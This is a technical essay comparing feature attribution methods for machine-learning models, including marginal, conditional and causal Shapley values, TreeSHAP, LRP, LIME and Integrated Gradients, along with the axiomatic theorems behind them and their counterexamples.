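This is good evidence that marginal values can mislead someone who wants to know why a point is unusual. It is weaker evidence about the forest, because the correct answers are based on how Frye and colleagues built the data, and the forest may detect outliers for a different reason.

In their second experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. A company could use the same trick to make a biased model look unbiased, because other features can stand in for sex.

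Conditional values also have a theoretical advantage when the aim is to learn about the data. If a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, the conditional v(S) is the probability of that outcome given only the features in S, so the scores measure how informative each feature is. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features, such as use of other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and divided the accuracy among the features by Shapley's rule. The result agreed with the conditional scores of the original forest.

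### Where the two sides part

The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 give the same output for every input that occurs in the copied-feature data. At (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are (1/4, 1/4) for all three models, while the marginal Shapley values are (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4), respectively.

If x₁ is sex and x₂ is a perfect proxy for it, all three models make the same decision for every applicant, so someone who cares only about who gets a loan has no reason to distinguish them. The difference does matter to a lawyer who needs to know whether the model uses the sex field, and to an engineer who worries that the two columns may stop matching next year, but conditional values can't help either of them.

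When two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, no attribution method can satisfy both the dummy property and completeness if its scores depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data. Such a method must give the same scores to f = x₁ and f = x₂, because the two models have the same outputs on those inputs. The dummy property requires x₂ to score zero in the first model and x₁ to score zero in the second, so both scores must be zero in both models. But completeness requires them to sum to 1/2.

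*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. It describes marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". Kumar and colleagues are more pessimistic and call the choice a catch-22. They object that conditional values require estimating up to 2ᵈ conditional distributions, which is difficult, and that the resulting scores depend on which redundant columns are included.

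The product of two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, illustrates their point. At (1, 1), the conditional scores are 3/8 each. Adding a third column, C, that copies B raises A's score to 5/12 and gives B and C 1/6 each. The model and its predictions are the same, but A now scores higher than B, and B and C together score 1/3, less than the 3/8 B had alone. Two auditors who differ only in whether they count C as a feature would report different results.

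Researchers still disagree. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out both positions and mainly uses conditional values. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, side with Janzing. They argue that when the goal is to understand a trained model, its behaviour outside the training data can itself be of interest. This reply to the complaint about impossible inputs works for an engineer checking how a model might fail, but hardly for a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis.

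*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) looks for a theoretical basis for choosing the value function v. A conditional expectation approximates the model better than any other function of the known features, and geometrically it is an orthogonal projection. The paper favours recent proposals to use oblique projections instead, which explicitly account for dependence between features.

### A compromise and its price

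Marginal and conditional values share a weakness, according to Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. Someone can manipulate either by changing the model only where data are rare. A conditional expectation may itself depend on rare points, if the known features have an unusual combination of values. They propose multiplying the model's output by the probability density p of the input:

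v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

The joint baseline value function v fills in unknown features from a single baseline x′, but gives no weight to inputs that never occur, since they have p = 0. Yeh and colleagues prove that it is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, one of which limits how much v can change when the model changes only in regions of low density.

A modified dummy axiom requires a feature to add nothing to v if neither the model nor the density depends on it. The axiom doesn't apply to the copied-feature example, because the density depends on x₂: (1, 1) occurs and (1, 0) does not. With baseline (0, 0), v is 0 for every set except the full one, where it is 1 × 1/2. The scores are therefore (1/4, 1/4), so x₂ gets credit here too, although the model doesn't use it.

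The method also changes the sum of the scores to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′). Suppose a model always returns 1 and the data consist of (1, 1) with probability 0.6 and (0, 0) with probability 0.4. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the joint baseline scores at (1, 1) are 0.1 each, although the model ignores both features. The scores reflect both the prediction and how common the input is, so they are poorly suited to explaining a decision to a loan applicant.

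The joint baseline score resists manipulation better. Yeh and colleagues trained a deliberately biased income model on census data, then fine-tuned it to reverse its dependence on sex on inputs unlike the data. More than 99% of test predictions stayed the same. The single-baseline and marginal scores for sex turned negative, and two estimates of the conditional score fell by more than half, while the joint baseline score fell only slightly. This qualifies Frye and colleagues' claim that conditional explanations are safe from such manipulation, at least for the estimates that people can compute.

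On images, the best method depended on which quantity was tracked. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured the area under the curve as either the output or the output times density fell, where lower is better. The joint baseline method, which divides up output times density, did best on that quantity (0.207, against 0.270 for single-baseline Shapley values and 0.348 for conditional ones). Single-baseline values, which divide up the output alone, did best when only the output was tracked (0.504, against 0.549 for the joint baseline method).

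*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a method that sets features by intervention, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but averages only over inputs inside a chosen region, such as one where the data are dense. If that region contains only the inputs that occur, the three equivalent models again get identical scores, so this method can't satisfy both completeness and the dummy property either.

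### Trees that compute the same function

TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for computing SHAP values for decision trees and ensembles of them, has two versions. The interventional version computes marginal values from a set of background data. The path-dependent version needs no background data and uses counts stored in the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch the input would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

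The designers of path-dependent TreeSHAP meant it to approximate conditional values, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* shows that it generally computes neither conditional nor marginal values. Scott Lundberg, its main author, told Sundararajan and Najmi that the feature distribution it assumes is the one "generated by the tree".

A feature that appears in no tree always gets zero, but one that appears in a split can get a nonzero score even if it doesn't affect the output. Suppose the pairs (x₁, x₂) = (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 40% of the data, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 10%. Two trees both compute f = x₁. The first splits only on x₁, while the second splits on x₂ and then on x₁ in both branches. For the input (1, 1), the first tree gives the scores (0.5, 0).

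In the second tree, when only x₂ is known, the algorithm follows the x₂ = 1 branch. There 80% of the training rows have x₁ = 1, so v = 0.8 instead of the average of 0.5. The scores are (0.35, 0.15), so x₂ gets credit even though the model ignores it.

A trained ensemble is unlikely to split on a feature whose effects cancel everywhere, so this exact violation may be rare. More broadly, the scores depend on how the splits are arranged, which violates implementation invariance. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* constructs two trees that compute the same function but whose top-ranked features differ for a sizeable part of the data. Liu and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, path-dependent scores can remain different from the marginal SHAP values however large the sample.

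### Credit passed backwards through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a neural network's output and passes credit back one layer at a time to the inputs. The rule for dividing credit at each unit determines whether an unused feature gets zero credit.

A network with two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and output h₁ − h₂ returns x₁ whenever both inputs are nonnegative. At (1, 1), the hidden units are 2 and 1, and the output is 1. One common kind of LRP rule passes credit only through positive contributions. It assigns the whole output to h₁ and splits that credit equally between the inputs, so x₂ gets 1/2. A rule that keeps negative contributions assigns 2 to h₁ and −1 to h₂, so x₂ gets 1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, for a total of 0.

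The failure therefore occurs only with particular LRP rules. Sarpong and Commey list a known result that, in networks of this kind without constant terms, one LRP rule is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient. That product is always zero for an unused feature.

Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer, can also lose guarantees that hold when Shapley values are computed for the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the network multiplies the first two features first, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if it multiplies the last two first. Shapley values computed on the whole function give each feature 1/3.

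### Coincidences in LIME's samples

LIME estimates its scores by regression, so it can credit an unused feature that correlates with the output in the altered inputs it samples. Suppose a text classifier ignores the second word of a three-word text and returns 1 if the first and third are both present, and 0 otherwise. LIME draws four versions of the text: all three words, the first word alone, the third word alone, and none. The outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. In this sample, the second word is present exactly when the output is 1, so an unpenalised linear fit gives it a coefficient of 1 and the other two words coefficients of 0.

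This error can shrink with more samples, because some of them would break the coincidence. Correlated perturbations are a more lasting problem. If a sampler always switches two components on or off together, the regression can determine only the sum of their coefficients. Even if the model uses only the first component, every split of that sum fits equally well, and a penalty on squared coefficients picks an even split. More samples of the same kind would not help. Making LIME's altered inputs more realistic by preserving correlations can therefore bring back the problem that conditional Shapley values have.

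### What current software computes

A person who asks for "SHAP values" may get any of these quantities, depending on the package and its settings. According to SHAP's documentation, the default for tree models since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses the interventional (marginal) version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. A user who passes only the model therefore gets scores that can depend on how the trees arrange their splits. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes recent TreeSHAP releases as using marginal values by default, which is true only when the user supplies background data.

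Other packages differ:

- shapiq, a Python package that also explains tree models, uses the path-dependent version unless the user chooses otherwise.
- XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular libraries for training tree ensembles, also use it, as Liu and colleagues note.
- *shapr* estimates conditional values in R and Python.
- xplainfi offers both marginal and conditional versions of SAGE.

SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows for the interventional version. Liu and colleagues found that the software used at most 100. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released in May, logs a message when it samples fewer rows than the user supplied. A small sample makes the scores of features the model uses less accurate, but features it ignores still score zero, because the proof of that property holds for any set of background rows.

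## Do the axioms single out one correct method?

All of these packages compute Shapley values or something close to them, and the usual argument for Shapley values is that no other method satisfies a short list of reasonable axioms. The theorem behind this argument is correct, but it applies only after someone has chosen the game v(S), including how v fills in unknown features and from which baseline. The corresponding theorem for Integrated Gradients (IG) was false as first published, and the repaired versions rely on extra axioms that not everyone would want.

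### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that, for games in which the empty team earns nothing, exactly one rule for dividing the payoff satisfies completeness, symmetry, the game version of the dummy property, and additivity. Subtracting the baseline prediction from every v(S) makes the empty-team condition hold for a model. Additivity, which is linearity without the scaling, requires the scores for the game v + w to equal the scores for v plus the scores for w.

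The proof breaks a game into simple pieces. For a set of features T, the unanimity game u_T pays 1 to any team that contains all of T and 0 to any other team. In the game c·u_T, where c is any number, three of the axioms already determine every score:

- A feature outside T never changes the payoff, so the dummy property gives it 0.
- The features in T play the same role, so symmetry gives them equal scores.
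- Completeness makes the scores sum to c, so each feature in T gets c/|T|.

Every game is a sum of such pieces in exactly one way. We find the multiples by working up from the smallest teams. The multiple for {1} is v({1}), the multiple for {1, 2} is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}), and so on. Additivity then gives the scores for the whole game. Shapley's formula satisfies all four axioms, so it must give these same scores.

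For example, suppose v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 3. This game is the sum of the unanimity games for {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. Feature 1 gets 1 from the first, 0 from the second and 1/2 from the third, so it scores 1.5, and feature 2 scores the same.

Dropping any one of the axioms allows other rules. Without symmetry, one could always add feature 2 first, which gives the scores (2, 1). Without the dummy property, one could split the payoff equally among all features, used or not. Without additivity, one could split it equally among the features that are not null players. Without completeness, one could double every Shapley value.

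The same result can also be proved without assuming additivity. Van Batenburg sets out a 1985 theorem by the game theorist H. Peyton Young that Shapley's rule is the only one with completeness, symmetry and monotone consistency. Monotone consistency means that a feature's score can't fall from one game to another if none of its marginal contributions fall, so a feature with the same marginal contributions in two games must have the same score in both. Deleting a piece c·u_T from a game therefore can't change the score of any feature outside T. So if we know the scores for games with fewer pieces, we know the score of every feature that is missing from at least one piece. The features that appear in every piece are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness determine their scores.

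### SHAP's theorem and its missing axiom

Lundberg and Lee based their theorem for SHAP on Young's. They stated it for three properties: local accuracy (their name for completeness), missingness and monotone consistency. They left out symmetry, claiming that it followed from the others.

Monotone consistency doesn't guarantee that features with the same role get equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in 2020, using x₁·x₂·x₃ with all features equal to 1 and the usual baseline of zero. If we always add the features in the order 1, 2, 3, the third gets all the credit, although all three play the same role. This rule still has monotone consistency because each score is one of the feature's marginal contributions, so it rises whenever all of them rise.

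Van Batenburg's thesis of October 2025 gives a full proof of a corrected theorem, which differs from the original in three ways:

- Symmetry returns as an axiom, but only for components present in the explained input, since the unrestricted version contradicts missingness.
- Monotone consistency compares marginal contributions only across sets of present components. The original also required the comparison to hold for sets with absent components, which shouldn't matter to the explanation.
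- The weights in the formula change. With two of three components present, and an output that rises from 0 to 1 to 2 as they are switched on, the printed formula gives each present component 1/2. The scores then sum to 1 instead of 2. The corrected weights give each of them 1.

The fixed-order rule violates neither local accuracy nor consistency, which contradicts Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that any method not based on Shapley values must violate at least one of them. A person who rejects the rule therefore has to appeal to symmetry. The Shapley values satisfy symmetry, so this counterexample does not discredit them.

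Monotone consistency also guarantees less about the model than its name suggests, because it is a condition on v. For example, the one-feature model x responds at least as steeply as min(x, 0) everywhere. But if the input 0 is explained with baselines of −1 and 1, each used half the time, the feature scores 1/2 in min(x, 0) and 0 in x, where the outputs at the two baselines cancel. The axiom permits this because the feature's marginal contribution to v is smaller in x.

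### Paths from the baseline to the input

IG adds up slopes along a straight line, but one could use any other path γ(t) that runs from the baseline at t = 0 to the explained input at t = 1:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. For x₁·x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), changing feature 1 first gives the scores (0, 1), and changing feature 2 first gives (1, 0). The straight line gives (1/2, 1/2). Shapley values with a single baseline are the average of the scores over all d! paths that change one feature at a time, so here they are also (1/2, 1/2).

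Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones with completeness, linearity, the dummy property and implementation invariance. They cited Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the cost of a project as proof. In that setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share can be negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that neither condition holds for neural networks. Without these conditions, the axioms also allow paths that double back.

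Such paths can give a feature a negative score even when raising it never lowers the output. For example, raising x₂ never lowers x₁·x₂ on the unit square. Suppose a path goes from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) back to (0, 0), then through (0, 1) to (1, 1). Feature 1 rises twice while x₂ = 1, which adds 2 to its score. Feature 2 falls once while x₁ = 1, which subtracts 1 from its score. The other moves add nothing because the feature that stays fixed is 0. The scores are therefore (2, −1), which sum to 1 as completeness requires.

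Lundstrom and colleagues exclude these cases with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It forbids negative scores when the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their explained values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restates the resulting theorem that a method has completeness, linearity, the dummy property and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. The weights may depend on the input and the baseline, but not on the model.

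This result covers smooth models and extends to networks with kinks as long as the paths rarely run along a kink. The condition matters in practice. For example, IG is undefined for max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂.

### Symmetry is not enough for the straight line

The theorem leaves infinitely many methods, including both IG and single-baseline Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed narrowing the choice to IG by requiring symmetry and using one path instead of an average. They preferred one path mainly because it takes less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and so 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas IG needs at most a few hundred gradient evaluations. This is a good reason to use IG, but it is not evidence that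 its scores are more correct.

Even among methods that use a single path, symmetry doesn't single out the straight line. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) noticed that the axiom applies only to features that have the same baseline value and the same value in the explained input. A method for two features could therefore use the straight line in those cases and change feature 1 first in all others. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 2) with baseline (0, 0), this method gives (0, 2), while IG gives (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) is a less artificial case. It bends the path to reduce noise in the scores and still preserves symmetry, but its path depends on the model, so linearity is no longer guaranteed.

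To exclude the artificial method, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires that scores not depend on a feature's units or zero point. A temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. In the example above, measuring feature 2 in units twice as large changes the input from (1, 2) to (1, 1) and the model to 2·x₁·x₂. The artificial method then uses the straight line and gives (1, 1) instead of (0, 2), which violates the axiom. Among methods based on a single path without reversals, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

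### Where IG and Shapley values disagree

Single-baseline Shapley values also have symmetry and affine scale invariance, along with completeness, linearity, the dummy property and non-decreasing positivity. Yet they often differ from IG, as these examples with a baseline of zeros show:

| Model | Input | IG | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
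| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |
| x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ | (1, 1) | (100/101, 1/101) | (1/2, 1/2) |

For the minimum, IG credits only the smaller feature, because it is the one that limits the output all along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". (Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case, the minimum at (5, 1), but the correct values are again 1/2 each.)

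Sundararajan and Najmi looked for axioms that would separate IG from the Shapley value. One is demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature in the explained input must not lower its score. IG violates this for min(x₁, x₂). With x₂ = 3, raising x₁ from 2 to 4 reduces its IG score from 2 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller feature. The Shapley value of x₁ instead rises from 1 to 1.5.

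Shapley values in turn violate proportionality, which requires scores to be proportional to the feature values when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. In the second row of the table, the Shapley values of 170 and 46 are not in the required ratio of 5 to 1, while 180 and 36 are.

According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Shapley values with a single baseline are the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy property, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only such method is IG. Both lists also need completeness, since doubling all the scores would still satisfy the other axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi derived both results from theorems about cost sharing, and Lundstrom and colleagues object that this leaves the same gap as in the original IG proof. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed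 the gap for IG by proving that it is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. It follows that no method can satisfy these five axioms and demand monotonicity.

They also derive IG in other ways. One replaces proportionality with a rule about slopes. If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change must not be greater either. Shapley values break this rule for (x₁ + x₂)³, whose slopes are the same in both features, because they are 34 per unit for feature 1 and 46 for feature 2. Another starts from products of powers and requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its exponent, as in the last row of the table.

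Whether these axioms are attractive depends on the features. Proportionality makes sense for a return on pooled investments, where every dollar is alike, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks more natural there than in machine learning. It is hard to see why it should apply to a model that combines age with blood pressure. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

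IG and Shapley values are more closely related than they appear in the table. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if we divide each feature's change into m equal steps and treat every step as a separate player, the Shapley values approach IG as m grows, provided the model is smooth. Shapley's axioms hold in both games, and the two methods disagree because they define the players differently.

### The baseline stays open

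The uniqueness theorems also assume a fixed baseline. In the product example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes both the IG scores and the Shapley values from (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1), and using the input itself as the baseline makes them (0, 0). All three pairs of scores satisfy the axioms, because no axiom relates scores for different baselines.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard this freedom as useful. For a refused loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for anything that can't change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can act on. Such a baseline would be unsuitable for a discrimination audit, though, because if it keeps the applicant's own sex, sex scores zero even in a model that openly discriminates by sex.

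A similar problem arises with image networks. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero under integrated gradients (IG), even when the network relies on them to recognise a blackbird. Lundstrom and colleagues list several attempted remedies, including averaging over a black and a white baseline and using training images as baselines.

When a method averages over a distribution of baselines, its scores also depend on how the baselines are drawn. Suppose the data for x₁·x₂ consist of (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal numbers. If we draw whole rows as baselines, the scores at (1, 1) are (1/4, 1/4). If we draw each feature from its own column, the baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0) also occur, and the scores become (3/8, 3/8). Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to show that two procedures that both ignore the link between known and unknown features can differ even in the total they divide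 among the features.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* separates three choices behind any method that removes features: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove features, and how to summarise the results. The paper lists fifteen methods that all use Shapley's weights for the summary but differ in the other two choices. Shapley's axioms concern only the summary. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report the reference and the value function with the scores.

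### Is additivity a fair requirement?

Shapley's proof relies mainly on additivity, which is also the axiom that critics trust least. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the dummy property. Kumar and colleagues see no clear meaning in the sum of two games and argue that the axiom makes Shapley values uninformative for models whose features interact.

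One example is a product of d independent features that each average zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected product is 0, so v(S) = 0 for every set except the full one. Every feature therefore gets the same score, f(x)/d, however far it is from its average. For x₁·x₂ at (100, 0.01), both features score 1/2, although x₁ is far from its average and x₂ is close to it.

The example is a good reason to be careful with Shapley values, but additivity doesn't cause the problem. The game is a single unanimity game, so symmetry and completeness alone force the equal split. The information about the sizes of the two features disappears earlier, when v reduces the model to a payoff for each team.

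Kumar and colleagues also point out that, without additivity, a rule that gives null players zero and splits the total equally among the other players would satisfy all the remaining axioms. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, this rule returns (2, 2) instead of (3, 1). They concede that additivity seems necessary to say anything meaningful about an additive model, but they object that it offers no comparable help with other models.

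Defenders of Shapley values have two replies to objections against additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi defend linearity on the grounds that an attribution should keep whatever linear structure the model has. The second reply is that Young's theorem derives the same values from symmetry, completeness and monotone consistency, without assuming additivity, so a critic who accepts the first two would have to reject monotone consistency as well. The equal-split rule, which divides the total equally among the features, violates monotone consistency. For 3x₁ + 5x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, reducing the coefficient of x₂ from 5 to 1 lowers feature 1's score from 4 to 2, although its own contribution is always 3. The second reply is better because it relies on a property whose absence might matter to users. Neither reply settles how to interpret an equal split of an interaction.

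### Starting from simple models instead

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, take nearly the opposite view. They keep linearity but consider completeness and the dummy property too restrictive as general requirements, so they drop both. For example, if a model depends on only one feature, those two axioms together require that feature to receive the whole change in output. With linearity added, each feature in a sum of one-feature models must receive the whole change in its own term.

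For other smooth models, they show that the scores equal the gradient at any chosen point, multiplied by the change in each feature, plus a remainder. The remainder's size is at most L·d·M/2, where M is the model's greatest curvature and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly. They conclude that methods with these axioms tend to resemble gradient times input and may share its faults.

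This conclusion is stronger than the bound supports. For x₁·x₂, M is 1 and L is at least √2 for any complete method, so the bound allows an error of at least 1.41, while the score vector (1/2, 1/2) has a length of 0.71. IG also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because no finite L works for it. Adding 0.001·sin(1,000,000·(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes its outputs by at most 0.001, but it changes the IG scores for the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) by 1,000 and −1,000.

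Their constructive proposal doesn't depend on the bound. They start with models that output 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and choose the scores for these models directly. In their main example, feature 1 scores zero if x₁ is outside the rectangle's range for that feature. Otherwise, its score is the width of the rectangle's range for feature 2. They reason that if the rectangle covers nearly all values of feature 2, being inside it is mostly due to feature 1. Feature 2's score follows the same rule with the roles reversed.

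A fine grid of rectangles can approximate any continuous model, and by linearity the approximation's score is the sum of the rectangles' scores. As the grid gets finer, the score of feature 1 approaches the model's average output with x₁ fixed at its explained value and x₂ ranging from 0 to 1. More generally, if close models must get close scores, every linear method computes a weighted average or sum of the model's outputs, with possibly negative weights, so choosing a method means choosing the weights. This argument has the same structure as Shapley's proof, with rectangles in place of unanimity games, but the researcher picks the scores of the building blocks instead of deriving them from axioms.

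The main example shows how much that choice matters. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), the scores are (1, 1/2), so x₂ gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. For a model that always outputs 1, both features get a score of 1. The framework allows subtracting the model's average output from each score, which fixes both cases by changing the scores to (1/2, 0) and (0, 0). For x₁·x₂, the corrected scores are (1/4, 1/4), which sum to 1/2, but the output is 3/4 above its average. The missing 1/4 comes from the interaction between the features. Shapley's rule would divide it equally, giving each feature 3/8.

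## Should an explanation respect the causal graph?

The axioms discussed so far don't account for how features affect one another in the world. Someone who only wants to know how a model uses its inputs doesn't need this information, because they can change any input and rerun the model. But predicting what would happen in the world requires a causal graph, since changing one feature may change others. For example, a person who stops smoking may also end up with lower blood pressure. Shapley values adapted to use a causal graph can give credit to features the model ignores, violating the dummy property.

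### Graphs and interventions

*Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and background conditions. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the paper's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

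The do-operator describes an intervention. To work out the effect of do(sprinkler = on), we replace the equation that normally determines the sprinkler with "sprinkler = on" and leave every other equation alone. The pavement gets wet, but the season stays the same. But someone who only sees the sprinkler on can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably hasn't rained. The conditional value function treats known features as observed, so they can carry information about their causes.

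One can intervene on the numbers entered into a model or on the things they describe. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the example of ice cream and drowning. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more of them if the sales figure entered is higher, although selling more ice cream does not cause more drownings.

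Under strict conditions the two kinds of cause coincide. Cheng and colleagues measure how much a prediction changes, on average, when a yes-or-no feature goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay fixed. If the average is not zero, the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that:

- the data include every relevant variable and reflect the causal graph faithfully;
- the model has learned the outcome's conditional probabilities exactly;
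- no feature is an effect of the outcome.

They also state the converse, but it fails when positive and negative effects cancel in the average. The ice cream model violates the first condition if its data leave out the weather.

### Two rules for relevance

Galles and Pearl call X causally irrelevant to Y, given Z, if changing X does not alter Y while Z stays fixed. X can be irrelevant to Y even when a path of arrows leads from X to Y. Let X and U each be 0 or 1, let M = X + 2U, and let Y be 1 when M is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Changing X changes M, and changing M can change Y, but changing X never changes Y. In their deterministic version, causal irrelevance satisfies all the axioms that hold for paths in a graph except transitivity, which fails in this example.

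Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, turn the idea into an axiom for attributions. A feature must score zero if setting it to its value in the case being explained never changes the distribution of the outcome, whichever other features one also sets. The condition covers interventions on combinations of features, unlike the causal notion from Raskutti and colleagues, which involves intervening on one feature alone. So neither coin in the earlier XOR example has to score zero, because setting one coin changes the outcome's distribution once the other is set.

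*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2023) proposes a much broader rule, the "blood relation axiom", which requires a feature to have positive importance if and only if it is "blood related" to the response in the full causal graph. Two variables are blood related if a directed path connects them in either direction or if they share an ancestor. A symptom therefore has positive importance when the response is the disease that causes it, even though treating the symptom may not change the disease.

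The two rules disagree about coffee in a simulation by Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*. Smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer, and both make people drink more coffee:

- risk = 2·smoking + 1.2·stress + noise
- coffee = 2·smoking + stress + noise

The formulas imply a correlation of a little over 0.8 between coffee and risk. The blood relation axiom requires a positive score for coffee because it shares ancestors with the risk, but causal irrelevance requires a score of zero because no intervention on coffee affects the risk. Someone deciding whether to give up coffee needs the score of zero. A clinic that wants to find high-risk patients, and has no record of who smokes, may well prefer the positive score.

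Janssen and colleagues defend their rule by pointing out that observational data can't distinguish X → Z → Y from X ← Z → Y. Both graphs imply that X and Y are related and that the relation disappears once we know Z. X is a cause of Y only in the first graph, so a method that uses only the data must either credit some non-causes or miss some causes. This argument is good when the goal is to explore a dataset, where missing a cause may be the worse mistake, but it doesn't apply when an experimenter can intervene to tell the graphs apart.

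Their own method removes from the other features all information they share with the feature of interest, then measures how much that feature improves prediction. They prove that the method satisfies the axiom if the variables are jointly Gaussian and no effects cancel along different paths. The scores describe relationships in a dataset rather than a trained model, so the dummy property doesn't apply to them.

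### One model, three graphs

The conflict with the dummy property appears when the graph is used to explain a model. Take the copied-feature example again, with f = x₁, two features that are always equal, and the input (1, 1). Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, fill in the unknown features by intervening on the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

They then apply Shapley's formula as usual. *Asymmetric Shapley values* instead keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. When no causal order is known, it averages over all orders.

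| Graph | v({2}) under do | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) |
| X₁ causes X₂ | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| Common cause | 1/2 | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |

For every graph, the other values of v are 1/2 when we know nothing and 1 when we set x₁ or both features. If X₂ causes X₁, setting X₂ to 1 makes X₁ equal 1 as well, so v({2}) = 1. The conditional rule gives the same values, so the causal and conditional scores match. The asymmetric method adds x₂ first, which raises v from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ scores 1/2 and x₁ scores 0.

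If X₁ causes X₂, or a third variable causes both, setting X₂ has no effect on X₁, so v({2}) stays at 1/2 and the causal score of x₂ is zero. Asymmetric values still give x₂ credit in the common-cause case, because they use conditional expectations and neither feature precedes the other. Heskes and colleagues consider this a mistake.

So when X₂ causes X₁, both methods credit a feature that the model ignores, and the asymmetric method assigns zero to the only feature the model uses. The dummy property and completeness together would require attributions of (1/2, 0).

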